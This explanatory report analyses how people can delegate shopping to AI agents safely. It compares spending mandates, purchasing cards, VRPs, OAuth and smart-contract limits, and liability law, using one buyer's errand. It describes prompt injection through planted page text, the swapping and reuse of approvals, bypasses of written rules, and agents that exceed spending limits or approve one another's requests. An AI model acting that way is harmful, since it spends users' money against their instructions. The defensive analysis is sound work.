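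The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. When Jing gave Claude Opus 5 only a written rule, the model blocked 3.3% of harmless cases but let through 89.8% of the attempts to bypass the rule. The two sets of cases differed, so the comparison shows the direction of the tradeoff but not its exact size.

Two of the faults found in testing would also matter for a wallet. The first version checked a description of the action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval and then swap the file. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, until Jing made each approval valid only once. A wallet that approved "running shoes, $95" without tying the approval to one finished order would have both problems.

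A second model could review the choice of shoes, which the gate can't judge, and might catch a final-sale item or the wrong size. But if both models tend to pick from the top row, the reviewer will approve the same overpriced pair. A model from another developer may help, since preferences in ACES varied between developers' models. Jing also cites an industry warning that agents can defeat separation of duties by approving one another's requests.

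### Keeping the planner away from the page

CaMeL, a system that Jing describes, splits the model's work to limit what planted text can do. A privileged model reads only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. A special interpreter, the software that runs the plan, enforces rules about what each piece of data may be used for. For Ana's shoes, it could work like this:

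1. The privileged model reads her request and writes a plan: get the listings, extract each price and size, choose the cheapest pair in her size, and order it.
2. The quarantined model reads the shop's pages and returns the prices and sizes. It can't place orders.
3. The interpreter runs the plan and records that these values came from the shop.
4. Before it submits the order or sends out Ana's address, it checks whether its rules allow that use of the data.

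A planted sentence can't add a gift card, because the quarantined model that reads it can't change the plan. The sentence can still make that model report a false price or size, so the system may buy the wrong shoes even though it follows the plan. The rules about data help with the privacy problem that spending limits don't solve. For example, they could allow the address to be sent only to the checkout page.

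This approach makes the agent less flexible. The privileged model has to write its plan before any model reads the shop's page, which is easier when the shop offers a standard catalogue than when the agent has to click through an unfamiliar website. The plan may fail if a cookie notice or a new checkout step appears, and letting the page's content change the plan would bring back the original danger.

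Another system, Task Shield, checks whether each instruction and action contributes to the user's goal. According to Jing, it reduced the attack success rate to 2.07% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, while the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks. The agent would have failed some of the remaining 30% anyway, so the defence caused only part of that shortfall. AttriGuard tries to determine whether an action comes from the user's request or from something the agent read. Either system could be used to check why a gift card is in Ana's basket, but neither is designed to detect that she is paying $20 too much for shoes.

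### Recording what the agent decided

When no rule can make a choice for Ana, she can at least find out how the agent made it. PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent might pick the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the cost into several charges without exceeding the budget. Afterwards, there is often no record of which choices the customer approved and which the agent made alone.

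The Legal Context Protocol is meant to supply that record. It stores the terms the merchant offered and the terms the agent accepted, and it pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. A $95 order from a shop Ana already uses might not be paused, so the record would mostly help her with complaints afterwards. A lower price threshold would pause more orders, but it would also lead to the careless approvals that studies of permission prompts have found.

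The record also has to show which terms applied to the purchase. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent between agents, points out that an agent commits a person to the terms of each service it uses, and may keep working under old terms after the service has changed them. A record of Ana's order should include the text of the refund policy on that day, because a link may later lead to a different version.

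It should also include the alternatives the agent saw. The agents in ACES had to explain their reasons before they chose, and a listing's position on the page still influenced their choices. An explanation written by the model may omit that influence. If the browser's ordinary software saved the listings the agent saw, Ana could find the $95 pair below the $115 one, and perhaps return the shoes while the shop still accepts them.

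### What a tighter mandate costs

If Ana lowers her limits, a bad choice will cost her less, but the agent will finish fewer tasks. Suppose the two shops sell five pairs she would be happy with, at $85, $95, $110, $125 and $139, and each pair has a 50% chance of being in stock in her size.

| Maximum per order | Pairs the agent may buy | Chance that at least one is in stock | Most she can lose on one order |
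| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 | 1 | 50% | $90 |
| $120 | 3 | 87.5% | $120 |
| $150 | 5 | 97% | $150 |

Raising the maximum from $90 to $120 makes success much more likely. Raising it another $30, to $150, increases the chance of success by less than ten percentage points but adds as much risk as the first increase, so Ana's $120 is a reasonable choice. With other prices, the best limit would be different.

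Each added condition can also make the checker refuse an order that Ana would have liked. A list of approved models keeps out gift cards and narrow shoes, but the agent has to stop when every approved model is out of stock. Requiring refundable terms excludes shops that describe their terms badly.

Narrowing the choice can improve the result, though, if it removes poor options. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did best with three good matches and worse with 100 results. If Ana spends five minutes choosing four pairs she would wear, she does part of the shopping herself, but the agent has fewer sellers to read and less room to choose badly.

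A refusal is also usually less trouble for her than a bad purchase. If the agent finds only the $125 pair, the wallet can send the finished order to her phone, and she can buy it with a fingerprint. If the agent buys the wrong pair for $115, she has to notice the mistake, return the shoes and wait for the refund. Tight limits therefore suit running shoes, which she can still buy next week. She might reasonably accept a looser mandate for the last seat on a flight home, because the seat may be gone by the time she answers.

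## Comparison with other ways of delegating spending

People delegated spending long before browser agents existed, and most of the older arrangements give the buyer more discretion than Ana's mandate does. They differ in who sets the limit, whether the buyer can widen it, how detailed it can be, where it is checked, how fast the owner can revoke the buyer's authority, and whether the buyer can pass that authority on. Each can be tested on Ana's errand, which is to buy running gear from two shops by the end of the month, spending at most $120 per order and $300 in total.

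### A shared card or password

Ana could give her card and PIN to a friend, Ben, and tell him what she wants. The payment system would treat every purchase by Ben as hers. It would accept a $139 pair of shoes, a $900 treadmill or anything else up to $5,000, because she told her conditions only to Ben. If he also had her passwords, he could change the delivery address or the card's spending controls.

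Stopping Ben is easy only if he cooperates. He may have written down the card number, so Ana would have to block the card as well as take it back. A new password helps only if the site also ends the sessions Ben opened with the old one. He could also lend the card to someone else, although banks' terms usually forbid Ana to share it even with Ben.

People still do this because they choose whom to trust. Ben knows that Ana didn't mean a gift card, he would phone her about a $125 pair, and he wants to keep her friendship. An agent in Ana's signed-in browser has much the same access as Ben. It can often guess what she meant, but it has no friendship with her to protect, and a sentence on a web page may redirect it.

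### An additional card

Ana could instead ask her card issuer for a second card in Ben's name on her account. His purchases would appear on her bill, and she could cancel his card without replacing her own. Ben normally can't raise the account's limit.

Some issuers let the main cardholder set a lower limit for the second card, while others let both cards draw on the full $5,000. A $300 monthly limit would keep spending within Ana's total. It wouldn't stop a single $139 order or a purchase at a third shop, and it would reset the next month unless she cancelled the card.

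Issuers give these cards to named people, so Ana can't order one for an agent. A virtual card with a low limit is the nearest equivalent.

### A purchasing card with a separate approver

Organisations add a second person to oversee spending. *Purchase Training*, a course from the US General Services Administration, describes how this works in the government purchase card programme, which the agency runs. A programme coordinator opens the account and sets a limit per purchase and a limit per month. The coordinator can also cap the number of transactions and block merchant category codes, four-digit codes for types of business such as restaurants or airlines. An approving official, typically the cardholder's supervisor, judges whether the purchases were necessary and proper.

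The bank automatically declines a purchase above either limit. Cardholders can request higher limits through the approving official or the coordinator, but no limit may exceed the spending power the agency has formally delegated to them. They may not share the card with anyone, even their supervisor. The bank immediately blocks any card reported lost or stolen.

Suppose an employee had to buy Ana's running gear with such a card. The coordinator would set the limits at $120 and $300 and block every type of business except sports shops. The bank would decline the $139 shoes. It would approve an order from a third sports shop, because the codes identify only the type of business, and it would also approve the purchase of a gift card.

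A bank can't enforce some of the rules. GSA gives the example of Joe, who needs a hundred widgets and asks the shop to split the order into two transactions so that each stays under a limit. GSA forbids this because all parts of a known need count as one purchase. A checker can add up orders from the same shop on the same day, but the total doesn't show what Joe needed. A supervisor who sees two receipts from one afternoon can ask him whether both orders were for the same need.

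Much of the supervision of government purchase cards comes after the purchase. The U.S. Treasury's *Government Purchase Cards* requires the cardholder to compare the statement with the receipts at the end of each billing cycle, and the approving official then verifies the records. A third person, the certifying official, ensures that the government ultimately pays only valid charges. But the billing office has to pay the bank on time even if some statements are missing, and sometimes before anyone has confirmed that the goods arrived. Many agencies therefore also require approval before each purchase, according to GSA.

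The US Army Corps of Engineers (2005) separated duties further, with a policy that no one person could initiate a purchase request, approve it, commit the money and receive the goods. It exempted purchase cards on the grounds that the cardholder and the approving official already provided enough separation.

Reviewing purchases afterward works on employees partly because they have something to lose. Under GSA's rule, if a cardholder buys something without approval and can't return it, the government pays the bill and recovers the money from the cardholder. When Ana reviews her agent's purchases, she can return the shoes or tighten the mandate, but the agent has no salary to deduct from, so the review doesn't deter it the way it deters Joe.

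Ana also has no colleague to notice if she misreads $1,200 as $120, because she sets the limits, approves the purchases and reads the statement herself.

### A power of attorney

A power of attorney is a legal document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another to act in her name. It may cover all her finances or a single task, such as selling a car. It allows more detailed limits than any other scheme here, because people and courts will interpret the words. Ana could write her whole errand into it, including "comfortable shoes" and "nothing she would want to send back".

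Enforcement of a power of attorney is much weaker. A shop won't study a legal document before it sells a $95 pair of shoes. A bank may read the document once, when the attorney asks for access to Ana's account, and then let the attorney use the account without checking each payment against it. If the attorney buys a $139 pair, nobody checks whether the document allowed it until Ana complains.

Legal duty is the main restraint on someone who holds a power of attorney. They generally have to stay within the terms of the document, act in the principal's interest and keep records, and a court can order repayment. They can't widen the power themselves, and in many US states they may pass it on only if the document expressly allows that.

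Ana can revoke a power of attorney while she has the mental capacity to do so, but she has to tell the people who rely on it. A bank that hasn't been told may honour the old document in good faith, much as a shop with an outdated revocation list may accept a cancelled mandate. People often sign a power of attorney so that it will continue if they lose capacity, which is a different need from the one met by a shopping mandate that expires at the end of the month.

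An AI model can't hold a power of attorney, because only a person or an organisation can owe the duties that come with it. Ana could appoint Ben, who might then use a browser agent, but Ben would still be answerable for what he did with her money.

### Direct debits and UK variable recurring payments

With a direct debit, Ana would authorise the seller to collect money from her bank account. The seller would choose each amount, normally after giving her notice. A UK direct debit mandate names the company but sets no maximum, which suits bills that vary, such as energy bills. If Shop A held a mandate, her bank would pay £139 as readily as £95, and she would have to notice the difference herself. She could cancel the mandate through her bank, but she might still owe the shop money.

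UK banks also offer variable recurring payments (VRPs), which come much closer to a mandate. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), part of the UK standard for such payments, describes how they work. Suppose Ana had a UK account and the same limits in pounds:

1. A payment provider, a firm authorised to start payments from customers' accounts, shows her the proposed limits and lets her change them.
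2. Her bank displays the limits, and she approves them with strong customer authentication (SCA), which requires two kinds of proof, such as her phone and her fingerprint.
3. When she buys something, the provider sends a payment order to the bank. She usually doesn't have to approve it.
4. The bank checks the order and has to reject it if it breaks a limit or if she has revoked her consent at the bank.

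The standard's limits are a fixed payee, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period and an expiry date. A period can be anything from a day to a year, and one consent can set maximums for several periods. Ana approves the figures at the bank that will enforce them, so neither the shop nor the provider can raise them alone.

Each consent has a fixed payee, so Ana needs two consents for her two shops. This creates the same problem as splitting a budget between sub-agents. Two limits of £300 allow £600 in total, and two of £150 can block purchases she would accept. The provider could track a combined total in its own software, but the bank would enforce only the separate limits.

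The first month's limit also depends on when the month starts. The provider can start the period on the day of consent or use calendar months. With calendar months, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days that remain. If Ana approved a £150 monthly limit on the 12th of a 30-day month, 19 days would remain, counting the 12th, and her first limit would be £150 × 19/30 = £95. The bank would accept a £95 payment for the shoes, but would have to reject it if postage added £4.

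A second version of the standard, Open Banking's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026), requires explicit consent for each payment, tied to one amount and one payee. It allows looser standing limits because Ana would see every purchase.

Open Banking's *An industry first* claims that VRPs offer more control than direct debit. The standards body has an interest in promoting VRPs, but the claim is fair for payment amounts, because a direct debit has no cap for the bank to enforce.

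Ana may not be able to use a VRP at a sports shop yet. Until recently, VRPs mainly moved money between a person's own accounts. According to The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch Open Banking payment scheme* (2026), the first commercial scheme launched on 2 June and initially covered government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services. Online shopping is planned for later. In their *Prioritisation Statement*, the UK's financial and payments regulators, the FCA and PSR, accept an estimate that this first phase will reach only about 1.2% of the potential market for recurring payments by its fifth year.

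### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth lets a person give an app limited access to an account, such as permission to read her calendar, without sharing her password. The app sends her to the account provider, where she signs in and agrees. The provider then gives the app an access token to present with each request.

The token's scopes determine what it gives access to, and they usually name functions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope can express read access to a profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. A scope couldn't express Ana's $120 and $300 figures either.

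Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a structured description of what the app wants to do. Modelled on the standard's own example, the request for Ana's shoes would contain:

```
type:      payment_initiation
actions:   initiate, status, cancel
amount:    USD 95.00
creditor:  Shop A
```

The provider shows Ana these details and records what she approves, and the payment service then enforces it. The provider must refuse a request with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. AP2 handles unknown limits similarly, but its checkers do this when the agent tries to buy, while an OAuth provider does it when the agent asks for permission.

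When a request contains several lists, it covers every combination of the listed items. If a service let an app list actions and shops, a request for "buy" and "subscribe" at Shops A and B would cover all four combinations. To allow buying at both shops but subscribing only at Shop A, the app would have to send two separate descriptions.

The standard's payment examples each concern one payment of an exact amount. A service could define fields for limits of $120 per order and $300 in total, but it would have to write those rules and track the total spent itself, and another wallet might define the fields differently. Zehavi (2026) points out that RFC 9396 has no standard way for a service to describe its types to an app, so developers rely on separate agreements. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a standard way to do this.

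An app can also request a token with fewer rights than Ana approved, which is useful if her agent needs to give a helper only part of its permission. As with macaroons, the narrower copy binds only whoever receives it, because Ana's original approval stays the same. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that no general method can decide whether one request covers more rights than another. For example, "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another.

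The request normally travels through the person's browser, where it can be altered. If tampering is a concern, the standard requires the app to sign the request or send it directly to the provider. This is especially important when an agent operates the browser, because the agent might change $95 to $950 before the request reaches the provider. The agent could also click "agree" unless the consent page were on a trusted surface.

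How quickly Ana can stop the agent depends on the payment service. A service that checks each token's status with the provider rejects a revoked token at the next request, but one that only reads a signed token may keep accepting it until it expires, an hour after it was issued in the OAuth standard's example. Many OAuth tokens also work for anyone who has a copy, so the agent can pass one on without asking Ana.

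### Smart contracts with spending limits

MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, lets one account spend from another within limits. It enforces these limits with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The owner signs a delegation with conditions. When the other account tries to use it, contracts called caveat enforcers check the conditions and block the payment if any of them isn't met.

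MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* describes these limits using examples in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar:

- A fixed total lets Bob spend up to 10 USDC, in one payment or several.
- A periodic limit lets him spend 10 USDC a day and resets at the start of each day.
- A streaming limit releases 10 USDC at once and then 0.1 per second, up to 100.

A fixed total of 300 USDC would apply Ana's budget to both shops together, which two VRP consents can't do. But this limit alone would let the agent send all 300 USDC to any address in a single payment. A developer would have to add rules for the $120 maximum, the two shops and the end date. MetaMask allows further conditions, but only ones the contract can test, and it can't check what is in the parcel. Both shops would also have to accept USDC.

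A periodic limit is weakest when it resets. If Ana chose $300 a month and no end date, the agent could spend $300 just before midnight on the last day of the month and another $300 just after. Purchasing cards and VRPs with monthly limits share this weakness.

The streaming limit is more useful for her. With t as the time since the start, the amount the agent can still spend is:

```
available = min(maximum, initial + rate × t) − already spent
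```

MetaMask's example reaches its maximum after (100 − 10) / 0.1 = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. Ana could release $95 on the first day and the other $205 evenly over 30 days, about $6.83 a day. The agent could buy the shoes immediately but would then have to wait about two weeks to spend another $95. A hijacked agent would face the same delay, which would give Ana time to notice the first bad order.

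Developers can get the units wrong here, as they can in AP2. USDC has six decimal places, so MetaMask's toolkit turns 300 USDC into 300,000,000 units. If a developer mistakenly used 18 decimal places, the number for ether, the limit would become 300 trillion USDC. One of the toolkit's defaults is safer than AP2's, where a limit that nobody fills in doesn't restrict anything. When a developer sets a limit for a token such as USDC, the toolkit automatically sets the allowance for the network's own currency to zero.

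Ana's main problem would be recovering a permitted but mistaken payment. If the agent sends $95 to a dishonest seller over the blockchain, there is no card issuer to reverse the charge, and she has to hope that the seller returns the money. *SoK*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues, lists irreversible transactions among the properties of finance that research on language-model security often neglects. It also cites an unaudited claim that agents on one platform, Virtuals, had paid each other over $3 million without any escrow or verification.

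Escrow would help, because a contract holds the money until the buyer gets what the seller promised, and otherwise returns it. But a contract can't verify that Ana's shoes arrived in the right size, so somebody has to report it. In Virtuals' own commerce protocol, "evaluator" agents make that judgement. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker could then target the evaluator, which brings back the danger of relying on a model.

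Revoking the delegation also takes a transaction, so if Ana revokes it while the agent is submitting a payment, the network may process the payment first. The delay is usually seconds or minutes, but money spent in that time is hard to recover.

### Why a loose limit can work for a person

Ana might sensibly give Ben a card with a $5,000 limit for a $95 errand. The limit is more than fifty times the price, so it gives her little protection. She relies mainly on Ben's understanding of the errand, and on the prospect of a quarrel or a court case to discourage him from abusing the card. If she gives the same card to an AI agent, she loses most of the protection that made such a loose limit acceptable.

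A capable model can supply some of Ben's judgement, though a badge on a shop page can still sway it. Reputation is a weaker check on the agent than on Ben. The agent's maker cares about its customers as a group and could lose many of them after a scandal, but one bad pair of shoes hardly affects its business. The law can hold the maker or Ana responsible but can't punish the model. Contracts and payment rules then determine who bears the loss.

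Software is better than people at applying spending limits consistently. A correct checker compares every order with the same limits, while Ben may forget that he has already spent $210, and a dishonest employee may hope that nobody reads the statement. The US Treasury requires purchase-card users to train before they start and again at least every three years, partly so that they know the rules and the consequences of breaking them.

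The purchasing card is a good model because the bank stops orders above a fixed amount and a person looks for bad purchases that the bank couldn't recognise. Ana could do something similar by keeping her $120 and $300 limits in the wallet and reading each receipt while she can still return the goods. She would have to keep the limits low enough that she could afford any bad purchases she finds too late to return.

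| Scheme | Who sets the limit? | Can the holder widen it? | How fine is it? | Where is it checked? | How fast can it end? | Can the holder pass it on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared card or password | The issuer; Ana's own limits are only spoken | Often, with the password | The whole card or account | Only at the card's own limit | When Ana blocks the card or ends the sessions | Yes, in practice |
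| Additional card | The issuer, sometimes Ana | No | Often one amount, if any | Card issuer | When the issuer blocks it | Possible, but usually forbidden |
| Purchasing card | Programme coordinator | No, but may request it | Per purchase, per month, type of shop | Bank, then approving official | When the bank blocks it | Forbidden |
| Power of attorney | Ana, in the document | No | Anything that words can express | Banks that read it; later a court | When those who rely on it hear | Often only if the document allows it |
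| Direct debit (UK) | The company chooses the amounts | Yes, the mandate has no maximum | One company | Mostly by Ana, from notices and statements | When the bank processes the cancellation | No |
| UK variable recurring payment | Ana, with the payment provider | No | One payee, per payment, per period, expiry | Bank | At the next payment after she revokes it | No, the payee is fixed |
| OAuth scope | The service defines it and Ana accepts | Only with new consent | Functions, usually no amounts | Service that receives the request | Next request, or when the token expires | Often, by copying the token |
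| Rich Authorization Request | The service defines the fields and Ana approves the values | Only with new consent | Amount and payee; more if the service adds fields | Service that receives the request | Next request, or when the token expires | Often, by copying the token |
| MetaMask delegation | Ana, when she signs | No | Total, periodic or streaming; other rules can be added | Smart contracts | When the blockchain processes the revocation | Depends on the contracts |
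| Signed mandate with a checker | Ana, on a trusted surface | No | Per order, total, shops, items, expiry | Wallet; the shop checks items | At the next order, if the checker looks up its status | Only within the same limits, if at all |

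## When a purchase beyond the permission still binds the person

Suppose Ana's agent buys a $139 pair of shoes although her mandate allows at most $120 per order. A working checker would have refused the order, but the agent paid with a card she had forgotten to delete from her account at the shop. Ana never permitted this purchase, but she may still have to pay for it, depending on agency law, her payment method and the terms she accepted.

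### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs people who act for others. The standard US summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute.

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it done. If Ana tells her friend Ben to spend at most $120, he has no actual authority to buy the $139 pair.

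Under apparent authority, in section 2.03, the shop can hold Ana to Ben's purchase if it reasonably believes that he may act for her and that belief traces to something she said or did. Suppose she once told the shop's manager that Ben buys her running gear, but mentioned the $120 limit only to Ben. The manager has no reason to doubt him, so Ana owes the $139. She can claim her loss from Ben, who broke her instructions. If she had told the manager about the limit too, the shop couldn't reasonably have believed that Ben was allowed to exceed it.

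Ben can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission. The rule puts the risk on Ana because she chose Ben and could have warned the shop, while the shop couldn't know what she had told him in private.

Ana can also bind herself afterwards. If she learns what Ben paid and wears the shoes anyway, she ratifies the purchase, and the law treats it as if she had authorised it from the start.

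### Does this carry over to software?

According to a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions, the legal consequences for that person are the same as with any other instrument. On this view, Ana bought the shoes herself with a faulty tool.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, also supports binding the person. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. But the act dates from 1999. Its official comments anticipate programs that learn and act autonomously, and they leave courts free to interpret the act to fit such programs. The Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, but it was deciding who accesses a website, not who owes for a purchase.

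Chopra and White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law should treat some programs as agents. A shop could then hold Ana only to purchases within the program's actual or apparent authority, which would depend on what she had told the program and what the shop knew. But Ana couldn't recover her loss from the program, as she could from Ben, because a program owns nothing.

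The company that runs the program has assets and can be a legal agent. Ana could argue that she appointed the company to shop for her and that it exceeded her instructions. The company would probably answer that it only supplied a tool, and it may have written that into its terms of service.

Judges who treat programs as tools must still decide whether an absurd deal made by a program is binding. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. Most of the judges asked what the programmer had known or expected when he wrote the program, and they didn't treat the trades as void for mistake. That test works better for a program that follows fixed rules than for a language model, because nobody wrote code to choose the $139 shoes.

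Either theory may bind Ana to an ordinary $139 order, because she bought the shoes with a tool or because the shop reasonably believed that her agent could buy them. In both cases, her position is stronger if the shop knew her limit. AP2 helps her with only some limits, because the shop receives her list of products while the dollar amounts go to her wallet. If the list named only shoes, the shop could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent could buy a gift card, but it could still claim one about a $139 pair of shoes if it never received her $120 limit.

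### Payments from a bank account

The money has usually left Ana's account before her dispute with the shop is resolved. Her chance of getting it back from her bank depends on the payment method. According to an article on Mondaq about payments by AI agents, this part of the law is largely settled, and mostly against the customer.

Regulation E (12 CFR part 1005) covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. It limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers, for example to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft. But under section 1005.2(m), a transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or access code, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary says the consumer is fully liable when such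 a person, for example a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave.

If Ana let the agent use her debit card, she therefore loses the $139 unless the shop takes the shoes back. Pressing "stop" in a separate wallet app may not protect her from later charges, because her liability under the regulation depends on whether she notified the bank.

Ana is unlikely to show that the transfer was unauthorised by arguing that a model isn't a "person", which the regulation defines as a human or an organisation. If the agent is only her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the agent's provider made the transfer, she gave the provider access.

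If planted text makes the agent type Ana's card number into a thief's website and the thief then uses it elsewhere, however, she has a strong argument that she never gave the thief access. The commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when someone obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. Her argument is weaker if the hijacked agent pays a dishonest shop, because the payment comes from software she chose to give access to.

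Suppose the agent stays within every limit but buys a $95 pair in the wrong size. Regulation E covers errors in the payment, such as a charge of $115 for a $95 order, but it gives Ana no right to a refund for her agent's mistake. She has to use the shop's return policy or ask her bank whether the card network's rules allow a dispute.

### Payments by credit card

Regulation Z (12 CFR part 1026) limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Under section 1026.12(b), use is unauthorised if the user has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit from it. The commentary leaves the question of whether authority exists to state law, so the rules of agency apply here too. Under the commentary, a cardholder who gives someone her card is also liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has told the issuer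 that the person may no longer use the card.

Mondaq concludes that apparent authority "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority, so Ana would probably owe the $139. She might also fail the second part of the test, because she has the shoes.

A credit card helps her more if something goes wrong with the goods. Under section 1026.13, she can dispute a charge for goods that she or her designee didn't accept, or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. She has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. If the agent ordered size 8 and the shop sent size 7, she has a good claim. She doesn't have that claim if the agent ordered size 7 by mistake, because the shop delivered what the order said.

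Shops worry that a customer who dislikes the agent's choice will present the complaint as a problem with acceptance or delivery. According to Mondaq, the shop bears the loss in practice if the dispute succeeds. A shop with too many such disputes may also face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large retailers can use contracts to shift the risk to the agent's provider, but small ones have less bargaining power.

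### Wire transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs wire transfers and most payment orders between businesses and their banks. Ana wouldn't normally wire $95 to a shoe shop, but her employer might let its agent pay a kit supplier by wire, with a $2,000 limit.

Suppose the agent sends $2,600. Under section 4A-202, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a signing key. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. Under section 4A-203, the customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. An employer that gave the agent its signing key can't easily prove that.

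However, the bank must also have followed any written instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept. If the employer gave the bank its $2,000 limit in writing, early enough for the bank to act on it, and their agreement allowed such an instruction, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to charge the employer the $2,600. If the limit was only in the agent's prompt, this requirement doesn't protect the employer.

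| Payment method | The agent pays $139 despite a $120 limit | The agent buys the wrong size for $95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card (Regulation E) | Ana loses, unless she had already told her bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Ana loses, unless the shop takes the shoes back |
| Credit card (Regulation Z) | Probably Ana; the issuer can charge her at most $50 if the agent had no authority at all and she got no benefit | Ana, if the agent ordered that size; the shop, if it sent a different one |
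| Wire transfer (UCC Article 4A) | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed procedure; the bank, if it ignored a valid written limit | The customer, unless the seller gives a refund |

### Claims against the agent's provider

Whoever bears the loss at first may try to recover it from the company behind the agent. The payment rules don't settle this claim, so according to Mondaq, courts will probably decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

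A claim is easier to make when a purchase breaches a recorded limit than when the dispute is about something nobody mentioned. If Ana's wallet provider promised to refuse orders above $120 and accepted one for $139, it broke its promise. In Mondaq's example of a harder dispute, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The passenger can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A provider could avoid such disputes by making customers approve each shop's terms before each purchase, but this would make the product less attractive.

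### What card networks, issuers and shops add

Private rules fill some of these gaps. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register with its network. Those companies must also verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated and keep records of each transaction, according to Mondaq. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance for agents' purchases, and its Verifiable Intent record is one way to document what the user approved.

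These requirements make it more likely that a limit exists and that somebody enforces it, but they don't guarantee Ana a refund. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

Kiplinger, a personal finance publication, describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI agents. This protection could help Ana when the shop delivers exactly what the agent wrongly ordered, which is the case Regulation Z handles worst. Before relying on it, she would need to check which agents and mistakes the terms cover.

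For other cards, Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, who says that banks treat an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. He recommends giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. An account with $300 in it and no overdraft would cap Ana's loss at the same amount as her mandate, even if the checker failed. But if she paid from that account, she would lose the right to dispute goods under Regulation Z. A virtual credit card with a $300 limit would cap her loss and preserve that right.

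Shops have started to write their own rules. Street (2026) reports in *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent* that Target's terms apply the same conditions to an agent's purchases as to the customer's own. Target doesn't promise that an agent will act "exactly as you intend", expects customers to review what their agents do and forbids agents it hasn't approved.

A clause like this makes it difficult for Ana to argue to Target that her agent had no authority, because she agreed in advance that its purchases count as hers. But if the order counts as hers, she should also have the same right to return the shoes as any other customer. And a shop's terms can't remove her rights under federal law against her card issuer.

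In September 2026, NatWest and Bank of America were among several banks that called for stronger safeguards on purchases by AI agents, ConsumerAffairs reported, citing Reuters. They warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, and that customers might not know whom to contact after a mistake. They want shops and providers to disclose when AI is involved in a transaction. The banks have an interest in this because they handle the complaints, but their warning about payment methods is consistent with the law. An agent that chose Ana's debit card over her credit card would weaken her rights even if the purchase cost the same.

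### The European Commission's proposal

US payment rules were written for people who lend their cards to other people, but the European Union may soon regulate shopping agents directly. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published a proposed regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the proposal has two parts. One would turn the EU's existing ban on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The other would add rules on subjects such as manipulative design, addictive features and fairness in contracts.

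*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes in detail the rules on agents in Articles 26 and 27. They cover software that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as making a contract, without human intervention. Software that can do this meets the definition even if the user approves every purchase. Article 26 applies to any business that offers such software to consumers, so it would cover both an independent agent and a shop's own assistant. The article does not cover financial services.

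When Ana first used an agent in the EU, she would have to choose one of three settings:

- She confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
- She confirms only certain contracts, which she defines by criteria such as a maximum price.
- She confirms nothing, and the agent makes contracts alone.

She could change her choice at any time. The provider would have to record it for her on a durable medium, such as an email, according to the Czech trade publication CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) adds that her criteria could include a time limit.

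The middle setting resembles a mandate with an approval threshold. Ana could let the agent make purchases of up to €120 on its own until the end of the month and have it ask her about anything more expensive. She would also need a rule for the €300 total.

Under Article 26(4)(b), the agent must also ask the consumer to confirm if its provider receives a payment for proposing the contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, and it must disclose the payment or conflict. This applies even if she chose full autonomy. An agent whose provider earns only subscription fees could buy Ana's €95 shoes without asking, but if the shop paid the provider €5 for suggesting them, the agent would have to tell her and ask her to confirm.

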